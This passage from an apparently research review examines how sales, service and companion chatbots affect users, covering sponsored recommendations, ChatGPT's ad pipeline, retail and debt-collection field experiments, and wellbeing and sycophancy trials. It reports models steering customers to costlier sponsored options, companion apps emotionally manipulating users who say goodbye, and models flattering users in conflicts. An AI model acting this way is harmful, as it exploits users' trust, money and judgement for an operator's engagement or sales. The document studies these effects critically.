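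One way to apply this is to ask whether customers would object if they could read the system prompt. Few would be surprised that a supermarket's chatbot suggests its own brand first, but many would object to an assistant that steered them to a flight at twice the price because the airline was a sponsor.

Users' expectation that a chatbot will favour its sponsor does not excuse everything it does. Even an obvious salesperson should mention that the alternative costs twice as much, and a payday loan can trap someone in debt however clearly the chatbot discloses the lender's sponsorship. Disclosure may also protect people less than this argument implies, since labels did little to reduce persuasion in the eBook shop.

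Treating wealthy customers differently is harder to judge. Losing $750 hurts a neurosurgeon less than a warehouse worker, so a chatbot that sometimes favours sponsors does less harm if it does so with customers who can afford it. But the neurosurgeon has not agreed to this, and Wu and colleagues worry that customers would have to pretend to be poorer to get good advice. Some models did the reverse, favouring the sponsor more often with poorer customers. Llama-4 Maverick, when it reasoned first, interrupted 53% of poorer customers' bookings to mention the more expensive flight, compared with 31% of wealthier customers' bookings.

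Telling a model to act only in the customer's best interests does not reliably stop it from favouring a sponsor. When the researchers added this instruction, most models recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally recommended it more often, in many cases over 90% of the time. The prompt still contained the original request to favour sponsors, so the instructions conflicted. An operator would have discovered the increase only by testing the chatbot.

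### How ChatGPT selects advertisements

In all the sponsorship tests, the model that wrote the advice also knew who the sponsors were. OpenAI says that it keeps the two apart in ChatGPT. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes the process:

1. **Retrieval.** Software turns the conversation into search queries and into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent its content. It uses these to find advertisements that might match.
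2. **Nomination.** A language model trained for the purpose interprets the conversation and nominates candidates. It takes several turns of the conversation into account, according to Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*.
3. **Filtering.** Separate checks cover relevance, engagement, the advertiser's budget and targeting, and OpenAI's advertising policies.
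4. **Auction.** An auction, and not the language model, determines the placement and the price.
5. **Display.** The system drops any advertisement that it deems inappropriate or that arrives too late. The rest appear below ChatGPT's reply, each with a neutral introduction by another model.

MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT* explains the second-price auction that OpenAI uses in a test of placements shared by several advertisers. The highest bidder wins but pays slightly more than the next-highest bid. If three shops bid $4, $3 and $2 for a click, the first shop wins and pays a little over $3.

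On 31 August 2026, less than 200 days after advertising launched in ChatGPT, OpenAI reported that it had tens of thousands of advertisers, was available in more than 40 countries and was bringing in revenue at an annualised rate of $1 billion, or about $83 million a month. By October, advertising had reached 89 countries. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) put ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion people a week, although subscribers to its more expensive plans do not see advertisements.

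OpenAI aims to reach $100 billion in advertising revenue by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). That is a hundred times the August rate, so the company will have strong reasons to look for more valuable forms of advertising than a link below an answer.

OpenAI is testing Sponsored Agents, a format in which a user who clicks an advertisement starts a conversation with the business's own agent. It announced the format in September in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. Users can ask the agent about a product's specifications or how to use it, according to 최 (2026), *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험*, on the Korean news site iNews24. OpenAI labels the conversation as advertising and keeps it separate from both ChatGPT's answers and the user's earlier conversation. The test is limited to some American advertisers.

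An earlier account of the format, Shopifreaks' *OpenAI tests a ChatGPT ad format where the click opens a conversation* (2026), describes how a business sets up its agent. OpenAI first builds a profile of the business from its website. The business then adds its own instructions, product listings and forms for collecting customers' details.

### What separation solves

If the separation works as OpenAI describes, it prevents most of the behaviour that Wu and colleagues found. A model with no information about who the sponsors are cannot favour them, and a labelled advertisement below the reply is not mistaken for advice. People in the *LLMAdBench* study also preferred labelled advertisements in roughly that position. Outsiders could test the claim by asking the same questions from accounts with and without advertisements and comparing the answers.

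Advertisements can be unsuitable even when they are kept separate from the chatbot's answers. If the woman whose washing machine will not drain asks ChatGPT for help, it might correctly tell her to clean the filter while the advertising system, which has read the same conversation, shows her an advertisement for a new one. Someone who cannot pay the rent might receive careful advice with a loan offer underneath.

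Protection against harmful offers then depends on OpenAI's advertising rules. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that these rules changed four times between March and August 2026, and that OpenAI now accepts some advertisements for health and financial products.

Sponsored Agents recreate the situation in Wu and colleagues' tests, because a business with something to sell writes the model's instructions. The label should at least make users expect a sales pitch, but a user who has just received impartial advice from ChatGPT may trust an agent in the same app more than she would trust a salesperson. An airline also has little reason to let its agent mention a rival's cheaper flight, so she would have to go back to ChatGPT to ask about one.

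The separation inside ChatGPT also does not affect the chatbots that shops, banks and travel sites run themselves. In these chatbots, a single model can both advise the customer and be given the operator's sales instructions, as on the imaginary booking site.

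## Sales, service and companion chatbots in real use

Some businesses have let researchers run randomised experiments on real customers in sales, customer service and debt collection. Others publish their own sales figures, which tend to suggest much larger effects. Chai and Meta also tested their chatbots on live users, but mainly to see what kept people talking.

### Generative AI at an online retailer

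Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, report seven experiments at one of the world's largest cross-border shopping platforms. Between September 2023 and June 2024, the platform added generative AI to seven parts of its business, each time for a random share of customers or products. The researchers had detailed data on five of them:

| What the AI did | What the comparison group got | Change in sales | Change in the share who bought |
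|---|---|---|---|
| Answered questions before a purchase | A notice that no help was available | +16.3% | +21.7% |
| Interpreted and translated searches | Basic translation | +2.9% | +1.2% |
| Wrote product descriptions | The existing description, if any | +2.1% | +1.3% |
| Wrote phone notifications | Standard messages by staff | +1.6% (not significant) | +3.0% |
| Rewrote titles of Google advertisements | The sellers' own titles | −4.5% (not significant) | −2.3% (not significant) |

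For the other two uses, the platform supplied only its own analysts' results, without margins of error. Translating live chats raised customer satisfaction by 5.2%, and an AI system that contested disputed card payments won 15% more often.

The chatbot that answered questions had by far the largest effect on sales. It dealt with people considering a product that the platform itself sold. About 6.0% of them bought something without the chatbot and 7.4% with it, or roughly 13 extra buyers per 1,000 people who asked a question. Spending per buyer did not change significantly.

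However, the comparison group had asked a question and received no answer, because the platform reserved its staff for people who had already bought something. Fang and colleagues therefore also compared the chatbot with human staff, and with a combination in which staff took over the questions it could not resolve:

| Who answered | Sales compared with no help |
|---|---|
| Human staff | About +12% |
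| Chatbot | +16.3% |
| Chatbot, then staff if necessary | +25.0% |

The figure for human staff is not in the paper but follows from its other comparisons. The difference between the chatbot and the staff could easily be chance, since the margin of error runs from 6% lower sales to 14% higher. Most of the chatbot's effect therefore seems to have come from giving customers any answer at all. The chatbot and staff together sold 11.5% more than staff alone, though the evidence for that difference is weak.

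The platform did not release the conversations, so the researchers could not tell how much the chatbot informed customers and how much it persuaded them to buy. In several of the AI uses, sales rose most among people who had previously bought little on the platform. These customers may have had more to learn from a good answer, but they may also have been easier to persuade.

Fang and colleagues estimate that the gains from four of the uses total about $5 per customer per year. The chatbot's share, $1.31 to $1.64, assumes that a typical customer asks it a question every two months. The experiment included only people who had already asked the chatbot a question, so the estimate is too high if most customers rarely do. Two of the researchers consulted for the platform during the project, and a third was an employee.

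### Returns and ratings

Unlike most sales studies, this one also included outcomes after the purchase. The researchers counted returns for a year and the share of ratings that were four or five stars. Returns fell by 3.9% with the AI's product descriptions and by 11.4% with its notifications. Returns did not change significantly with the chatbot, but there was weak evidence that favourable ratings rose by 4.5%.

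This is reasonable evidence that the chatbot did not lead large numbers of people to buy things they regretted. About 18% of the buyers in the chatbot group would not have bought anything without it. If customers normally return 10% of purchases (an invented rate) and half of these extra buyers had returned theirs, the overall return rate would have risen to 17%, which an experiment with about 3,000 buyers would almost certainly detect. If one in five had done so, the rate would have risen only to about 12%, and the experiment would probably not have detected the increase.

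Returns also undercount regret, because the average buyer in the chatbot experiment spent $27, and some people will keep a disappointing purchase of that size to avoid the trouble of posting it abroad. The researchers also had no data on whether customers came back to the platform in later months.

### Disclosure on sales calls

Customers may respond differently to the same pitch if they know that a machine is making it. The best-known field experiment on this, *Machines versus Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), predates chatbots based on large language models. It randomly assigned more than 6,200 borrowers to receive a highly structured sales call offering a loan renewal from either a voice chatbot or a person.

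Luo and colleagues found that a chatbot sold as much as proficient staff, and four times as much as inexperienced staff, when it did not disclose that it was a chatbot. When it disclosed this before the conversation began, purchases fell by about 80%, which would reduce 20 buyers in every 100 customers to four.

Chatbots sold as well as good human staff when customers weren't told they were talking to a chatbot, but disclosing it reduced sales. Customers who knew were curt with the chatbot and considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The drop in sales was smaller when disclosure came later in the call, and among customers who had used AI before.

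More than a billion people now use AI, so disclosure would probably put off fewer customers today. Its effect also depends on whether people take it in. Putting the word "bot" beside the name of Jessie, the chatbot that asked for charitable donations, hardly changed how many people thought Jessie was human, whereas an announcement at the start of a phone call is hard to miss.

The experiment gave operators a strong commercial reason to conceal that customers are talking to a chatbot, or to disclose it late. Luo and colleagues recommend late disclosure to limit lost sales, but by then the customer has already heard much of the pitch.

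### AI debt collectors

Debt collection allows a longer comparison, because a lender can track the same people's repayments for months after a call. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese online lender that used both AI and human callers. Every month, the lender entered a random 10% of its newly overdue debts above 300 yuan (about $42) into an experiment. People made all the calls for half of these debts, while an AI called about the other half until the fifth day and people then took over.

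By the fifth day, the lender had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue money from the borrowers the AI had called. After people took over, the gap shrank to 2 points by day ten and 0.8 points by day thirty, but it hardly narrowed over the next eleven months. These borrowers were also 1 to 2 points more likely to be late with each of the following twelve monthly payments.

Inexperienced human callers also collected less at first, but their colleagues made up the difference within a few days. A weak first attempt therefore does not seem to fully explain the lasting effect of the AI's calls.

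Promises may be part of the explanation. In the first call they answered, borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay if the caller was the AI. Those who did promise were less likely to keep their word than those who promised a human. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less obliged to a machine, or less ashamed of breaking a promise to one. But the AI's calls were also 31 seconds shorter on average, perhaps because it handled complicated situations badly.

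The lender almost always left calls about debts below 300 yuan to the AI permanently. The researchers compared debts just below this threshold with debts just above it, which should otherwise have been similar. The AI's shortfall reached 9 points after about a month and was still around 5 points after a year. Even allowing for callers' wages, the AI was less cost-effective than human callers, except on small debts, where it was about equal.

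This technology is now old. During the study, the AI improved most between August and October 2021, when an upgrade to its speech recognition and understanding raised early collections by 3 points. A current voice model would handle awkward questions much better, but a borrower might still not feel bound by a promise made to it.

AI can also help with debt collection without talking to anyone. In a Dutch field experiment by Yijun Zhou and Qingchen Wang, an algorithm that chose whom to call achieved higher repayment with fewer calls than human collection officers, according to Boltz (2024) in *Law Review (Economics)*.

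The Chinese borrowers did not necessarily benefit from being harder to persuade. The lender charged a late fee of 0.1% a day on top of interest, usually at 24% a year, and reported people to credit agencies after ninety days. Some borrowers probably gained by paying sooner, while others may have needed the money for rent, and repayment records do not show which were which.

### Amazon's sales figures

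Amazon (2025) reported that users of its shopping assistant were 60% more likely to buy than other shoppers, and Amazon (2026) reported that they spent over 40% more per order. These gaps are much larger than the effects in the retail experiments. The company also said that people who had tried Alexa+, its newer voice assistant, were joining the Prime membership scheme at a nearly 25% higher rate.

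Because shoppers choose whether to open the assistant, self-selection could produce a gap of 60% even if the assistant had no effect. Suppose that 1,000 people visit a shop. Some are ready to buy, and half of them will do so. The rest are browsing, and 10% of them will buy. People who are ready to buy have more questions, so they are more likely to open the assistant:

| | Opened the assistant | Did not open it |
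|---|---|---|
| Ready to buy | 110 people, 55 purchases | 200 people, 100 purchases |
| Browsing | 90 people, 9 purchases | 600 people, 60 purchases |
| All visitors | 200 people, 64 purchases | 800 people, 160 purchases |
| Share who bought | 32% | 20% |

Users of the shop's assistant are 60% more likely to buy than non-users, although the assistant has not changed anyone's decision. If the shop instead offered the assistant to a random half of its visitors and compared the two halves, including visitors who never opened it, the shop would find that about 22% of each half bought something.

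Selection can also explain larger orders. Shoppers probably consult an assistant more often about dishwashers than about toothpaste, so the orders of those who use one would tend to be larger even if it had no effect. In Fang and colleagues' chatbot experiment, which randomised access, the average buyer spent 4.5% less with the chatbot, with a margin of error from 12% less to 3% more. The experiment tested an older chatbot in a different shop, so it does not refute Amazon's figure, but it gives reason to doubt that Amazon's assistant causes most of the 40% difference.

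Amazon also described the sales it credits to Rufus, the assistant's predecessor, as "incremental", meaning that they would not have happened without Rufus. Smith (2025), in *Amazon says its AI shopping assistant Rufus is so effective*, explains that an earlier estimate of $10 billion a year came from "downstream impact", a measure that tracks purchases resulting from a conversation with Rufus over the next seven days. A rule that credited the assistant with everything its users bought within a week would count all 64 purchases in the example. To find the incremental ones, Amazon would have to estimate how much the same people would have bought anyway, which it cannot do just by tracking purchases for seven days.

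Amazon's Rufus probably still raises sales to some extent, since answering questions did so in the retail experiment. Smith also cites a Business Insider report that Amazon expected Rufus to contribute over $700 million to operating profit in 2025, including revenue from advertisements in its answers.

### How companion apps answer a goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what companion apps do when a user is about to leave. Many users say goodbye instead of just closing the app. In three sets of real chatbot conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, and the share was above half in some of the longest conversations. An operator can therefore often detect that a user is about to leave in time to respond.

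The researchers tested six popular apps 200 times each. The paper's summary calls these 1,200 farewells real, but a language model, GPT-4o, played the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged whether the app's reply was emotionally manipulative:

| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
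| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4%. The most common tactic, in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the companion would suffer, pressed the user to answer a question, or hinted at something worth staying for. In 13% of the manipulative replies, the companion described trying to restrain the user, for example by grabbing their arm.

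Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never used these tactics, which suggests they are easy to avoid. But the test does not show that the other operators intended them. A possessive character in a romantic role-play might behave this way because its creator wrote it that way, or because the model learned the behaviour from fiction. Chai had trained its chatbot to prolong conversations, yet it had the lowest rate of the five apps that used the tactics, so training for engagement does not by itself explain the differences.

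### How long users stayed, and why

To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues built a companion chatbot using GPT-4 and had 1,161 adults talk to it for 15 minutes. Each participant then sent a goodbye and received one of six replies at random. Participants could leave immediately or continue for up to ten minutes.

In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a goodbye and one of the replies in an imaginary app. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using it. The table combines the two:

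| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| A hook: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint: "Grabs you by the arm" | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure: "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Surprise: "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
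| Neediness: "I exist solely for you" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The paper's headline claim, that they increase engagement by up to 14 times, refers to the number of messages, and the multiple is so large because hardly anyone wrote again after a neutral farewell. The most effective reply kept people for about 80 seconds longer. If it worked equally well every night, that would add up to around eight hours a year, but it would probably work less well once users had learned to expect it.

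Also, the participants said goodbye because the researchers had told them to. In real use, someone in a hurry might ignore the chatbot's attempt to keep them talking, while a lonely user late at night might stay much longer.

The researchers asked participants how curious, angry or guilty they had felt after the reply, and how eager they had been to continue for fun, then tested which feelings statistically accounted for what they did next. Curiosity accounted for part of the hook's effect. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages after all five manipulative replies but not for the extra time, which suggests that annoyed people wrote a quick retort and left. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time, and guilt did not explain any of the effects.

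Another experiment with 1,160 people supports this more directly. The hook raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while expected enjoyment stayed at about 57. It worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

Many people also stayed to be polite. The researchers read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply. In three-quarters of them, users repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they replied courteously, sometimes reassuring the companion. One participant responded to a reply that described physical restraint by offering to talk again after eight that evening.

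In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, the hook made the conversation more "moreish" without making it more valuable to the user.

### The cost to the operator

The needy, pressing and restraining replies made people more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it to others. The needy and restraining ones also made them more likely to think the company deserved to be sued. One participant in the first experiment posted the companion's reply on Reddit, where others called the chatbot clingy and possessive or compared it to abusive former partners.

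This is the most direct evidence that a tactic can increase engagement now but lose the operator customers later. It would give a company a commercial reason to stop its chatbot from pleading with users. However, participants were only saying what they might do after reading two messages about an imaginary app. Someone attached to a companion chatbot might forgive the same plea or be touched by it.

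The hook kept people longest. They rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but were not measurably more inclined to leave the app, criticise it or support a lawsuit. Market pressure may therefore discourage the clumsiest tactics while leaving the most effective one in place. An operator could test whether the hook drives users away by giving it to a random group for several months and counting how many cancelled.

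### Whether the purchase was a good one

Field data rarely show whether customers needed what they bought, which is the outcome that matters most to them. Shops record what a customer bought, what she paid and whether she returned it. If a shop's chatbot persuaded her to replace a washing machine that only had a blocked filter, the shop would record a sale, a satisfied customer and no return.

Operators could often collect better evidence. The shop could ask an independent engineer to read a random sample of conversations that ended in a sale and judge how many of the old machines had needed replacing. A lender that sold loan renewals through an undisclosed chatbot could compare the default rate on those loans with the rate on loans sold by a chatbot that had identified itself. A higher rate for the undisclosed chatbot would suggest that the extra loans had gone to people who could not afford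 them.

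## Studies of users' wellbeing and judgement over time

Sales and usage records show little about how users' lives are going, so some researchers have asked the users. In the strongest studies, researchers assign people at random to different chatbots and follow them for a month. These studies cover general assistants and companions, not sales or service bots, so the researchers look for loneliness, dependence and poor judgement more than wasted money.

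### A month with ChatGPT

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published two linked studies in 2025, a randomised trial and an analysis of how people use ChatGPT. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, by Cathy Mengying Fang, Auren Liu and colleagues (2025), describes the trial. The researchers asked American adults to talk to ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They divided people into nine groups, each with a different combination of mode and task. The mode was text, a neutral voice, or an engaging voice instructed to be more expressive and responsive. The task was to talk about anything, to follow a daily personal prompt (such as what they were most grateful for), or to follow a daily impersonal one (such as how historical events shaped technology).

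The assignment affected how long people talked. Those assigned to text averaged 4.4 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 6.2 for the engaging voice. The researchers estimated these times from the messages. People who could choose their own topic talked for about a minute longer than the others.

The effects on wellbeing were much smaller. The table shows the differences after four weeks, apparently in points on each scale, between people who had spent the same amount of time with the chatbot:

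| Outcome | Neutral voice compared with text | Engaging voice compared with text | Personal topics compared with free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1 to 4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Contact with other people (0 to 5) | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot (1 to 5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 |
| Problematic use (1 to 5) | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 |

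A difference of 0.04 in loneliness is about a twentieth of a standard deviation, too small to notice in a single person. Most participants also started with very low scores for dependence and problematic use, so those scores had little room to fall.

These figures also do not give the full effect of being assigned a voice, because they compare people with equal usage and the type of chatbot affected usage. If an engaging voice made people lonelier only by keeping them talking for longer, this comparison would hide that harm.

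On average, participants became very slightly less lonely and saw slightly less of other people during the month. But everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so something other than ChatGPT, such as holidays or the season, may have caused these changes. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled completed the study and met its conditions. The nine groups ended up similar in size, but people who disliked the chatbot or found it upsetting may have been more likely to leave.

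### Heavy use and worse outcomes

In the correlation that attracted the most attention, people who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjustment for their initial scores. The difference was largest for emotional dependence, which was 0.10 points higher for each standard deviation of extra use.

The trial did not assign people to heavy use, so this result does not show that talking for longer harmed them. For example, someone whose partner moved out in the second week would have seen fewer people, felt lonelier and had more free evenings to talk to ChatGPT. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would not account for the later break-up. The engaging voice lengthened conversations by less than two minutes a day and also changed their content, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of talking for longer.

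*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in the same trial, people who were less sociable at the start used ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), and people who used it more became less sociable (−0.22). Yet those who were least sociable at the start tended to become more sociable, perhaps only because extreme scores usually move towards the average on retesting. The correlation of −0.22 means that usage accounts for only about 5% of the variation in how people's social contact changed.

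The heaviest user in the trial averaged 28 minutes a day, so its results for heavy use provide almost no evidence about people who talk to a companion chatbot for three hours every night.

Phang and colleagues used ChatGPT's records to study heavier users. Software classified more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as seeking support or expressing affection, without anyone reading them. The researchers compared a random sample of people who used Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's spoken version, with "power users", who had been among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

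Power users' conversations contained more emotional cues than other users' did, with some cues more than twice as common. But among roughly 6,000 power users, most rarely or never showed a given cue, while a few showed it in over half of their conversations. An average across all users would hide this small group, much as average satisfaction hid the susceptible 2% in the manipulation experiment by Williams and colleagues. In a survey with 4,076 responses, power users were only slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend.

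The researchers also followed power users over time. The share of emotional conversations stayed level or fell for most of them, but rose for a few. OpenAI did not know enough about those few users' lives to tell whether the chatbot caused the rise or they had turned to it during a difficult period.

### Liking a chatbot less and missing it more

A larger trial varied the chatbot's behaviour more precisely. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. About 89% completed the study. A third had already used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, mostly general assistants rather than companion apps.

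The researchers wanted to adjust how strongly the AI tried to form a relationship, through humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and interest in the user. They trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts a model's internal activity in a chosen direction, and applied it to Meta's Llama 3.1 70B:

Adjusted activity = original activity + λ × steering vector

At λ = 1 the model was effusive, at λ = −1 it was cold and formal, and at λ = 0 it behaved as usual. Participants could not easily talk the model out of its manner, though they might have if a written instruction had produced it. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal matters or British politics, with a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations.

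The table compares the relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) with the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0), on scales from 0 to 100:

| Measure | Average difference | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | The lead fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | No clear difference | Little change |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, slightly faster with relationship-seeking versions |
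| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, slightly faster with relationship-seeking versions |
| Intention to seek AI company in future | +5.8 | Measured before and after the month |

Psychologists distinguish between liking something (enjoying it) and wanting it (feeling driven to seek it out). The two usually go together, but in addiction people can want something more while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues found a mild version of this pattern with the warmer chatbots, which people enjoyed less over time but became sadder to part from.

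The divergence was modest. Participants rated the warm versions about three points less engaging by the end of the month. The warm versions' lead over the colder ones also shrank, and slightly more than half of that decline came from people getting used to the colder versions and liking them more. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so some of the rise may have been ordinary regret that the study was ending.

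The researchers also classified each person by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen. The largest group, 45%, liked the chatbot more and wanted it more. Another 23% wanted it more but liked it less, which the researchers call a signal of dependency. With only four weekly measurements of sadness per person, many people would fall into that group by chance. The comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed this pattern. Among people who also talked about personal matters, it was one more for every 11.

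None of this measurably changed people's mental health. The difference in emotional health between users of the warmer and colder versions was 0.00 standard deviations (margin of error ±0.05). This is good evidence against a substantial average effect within a month, though a few people may have been harmed and others helped. Participants felt slightly better just after talking to a warm chatbot, but this effect shrank over the weeks. An operator that measured mood at the end of each chat would have recorded a benefit that did not appear in people's health a month later.

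The topic of conversation had a small effect on emotional health. People who discussed personal matters scored 0.06 standard deviations lower at the end of the month than those who discussed politics. They did no worse than people in a separate study who had talked to the AI only once, so the personal conversations probably neither helped nor harmed them. But the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies, and the reported estimate for the benefit of political conversations does not fit well with its margin of error.

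Over the month, users of the warmer versions also moved 14 points towards seeing their chatbot as a friend rather than a tool. They were about five points more inclined to think that AI in general really is conscious, although most still thought it was not. A single conversation had no such effect.

People found the moderately warm version (λ = 0.5) most appealing, and the warmest put them off. An operator that tuned a chatbot for engagement would therefore probably end up near the setting that also produced the most attachment, rather than with a chatbot so affectionate that users would complain. Kirk and colleagues rated 100 models and estimated that the typical one released in 2025 was already at about λ = 0.3.

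### Flattering advice about conflicts

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied how a chatbot's advice affects users when it sides with them in a quarrel.

They began by measuring how often 11 leading models endorsed what users had done or planned to do:

| Type of message | How often people endorsed the action | How often the models did |
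|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 39% | About 48 points more |
| Posts on a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong | 0%, by selection | 51% |
| Statements about harmful, deceptive or illegal actions | Not measured | 47% |

The paper's main finding is that models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This figure seems to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, which would make it a difference in percentage points, not a ratio. The rates also exclude replies that neither endorsed nor rejected the action. For a typical model, only 885 of 3,027 replies to requests for advice took a clear side, so the models often did not explicitly endorse anything.

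The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real past conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Half talked to a version that endorsed their behaviour about as often as commercial models do, and half to one that disapproved. Those who used the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the other half did. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the experiments where people imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel, the effect on willingness to repair was two to three times as large, and the effect on feeling in the right was one and a half to two times as large.

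Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Three-quarters of those who had received disapproving advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had received flattering advice. The flattering advice mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may explain part of the difference.

People preferred the flattering chatbot. In the live conversations, they rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were 13% more willing to consult it again. Many called it objective or fair. People trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI rather than a person, but this did not reduce its effect on their judgement.

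Conlon and Schwardmann found that people liked a chatbot less when the researchers made it more sycophantic. This finding could be compatible with Cheng and colleagues' result because the two experiments tested different levels of sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues compared approval at roughly current levels with disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared current levels with stronger sycophancy. Both results would follow if people liked a chatbot that takes their side but grew tired of one that praises them excessively.

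The evidence of harm has two further limitations. The experiment measured participants' intentions just after the chat, not whether they later apologised. In the live conversations, no outsider had judged who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. If so, the disapproving chatbot misled them.

### What the user would otherwise have done

Ben Tappin, a co-author of the large study of political persuasion by chatbots, argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that this experiment does not show that chatbots harm people. He accepts that flattering advice had worse effects than disapproving advice. But one version of the disapproving chatbot had instructions to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and few people have an adviser like that. Without a chatbot, most would probably talk to a partner or friend,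 who may flatter them just as much. The comparison with human judgements has the same weakness, because the humans were mostly newspaper columnists and strangers on Reddit.

Whether a study finds that a chatbot helps users can depend on what the chatbot is compared with. In an experiment on loneliness that Tappin describes, people spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to a stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Talking to the chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to the stranger, while the other two activities did not reduce it. The chatbot therefore helped people who would otherwise have watched videos, but not those who would otherwise have talked to someone. The experiment did not test an evening with friends, which might have reduced loneliness more.

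Tappin's objection is sound if the question is whether people would be better off without chatbots. Cheng and colleagues call sycophancy harmful, but their experiments cannot establish that it is. Nobody has compared a flattering chatbot's advice with the advice that people's own friends would have given about the same quarrel.

The objection that friends may flatter just as much has less force for a company deciding how its chatbot should behave. The company is choosing between versions, so comparing two versions is the right test. A version that left users readier to make peace could still be an improvement. The weakness that matters for this choice is that Cheng and colleagues had no even-handed version. They tried neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval. The experiment therefore shows what a company would gain by replacing approval with disapproval, which few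 would do, but not what it would gain from a chatbot that asked how the other person saw things.

A friend also differs from a chatbot in ways that a measure of flattery doesn't capture. A friend may know the other person involved, remember past quarrels and eventually lose patience, whereas a chatbot is available at any hour and can agree as many times as the user asks.

### Lonely people and companion apps

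The same question arises with companion apps, whose users may already have had little company. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI. The version published in *Nature Human Behaviour* (2026), *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, describes the methods in more detail. Some participants also donated their chat histories for an extra $20. The preprint reports 464,687 messages from 237 people, while other accounts of the study report 413,509 messages from 244.

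People who used Character.AI mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing, especially if they used it intensively, confided in it a great deal and had little support from other people. Intensity was the average of people's answers to seven questions. Two were about time per day and the number of chatbots with which people could discuss private matters. The rest were about habits and feelings, such as whether the user would be sorry if the chatbots disappeared. A high score therefore reflects attachment as well as hours of use, and someone with few other sources of comfort could get one without spending many hours on the app.

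The survey measured users only once, so it cannot show whether intensive use or low wellbeing came first. People with fewer friends were more likely to turn to the app for company, and having few friends probably lowers wellbeing whether or not someone uses a chatbot. In a hypothetical example, lonely people average 4 out of 10 for wellbeing, others average 7, and the app affects neither group. If 60% of intensive users and 20% of light users are lonely, intensive users will average 5.2 and light users 6.4, which would make the app look harmful.

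Adjusting for the size of people's social networks can remove some of this gap, but it cannot account for differences the survey did not measure, such as a recent bereavement. The app could also be making a bad situation slightly better or slightly worse, and the survey could not show which.

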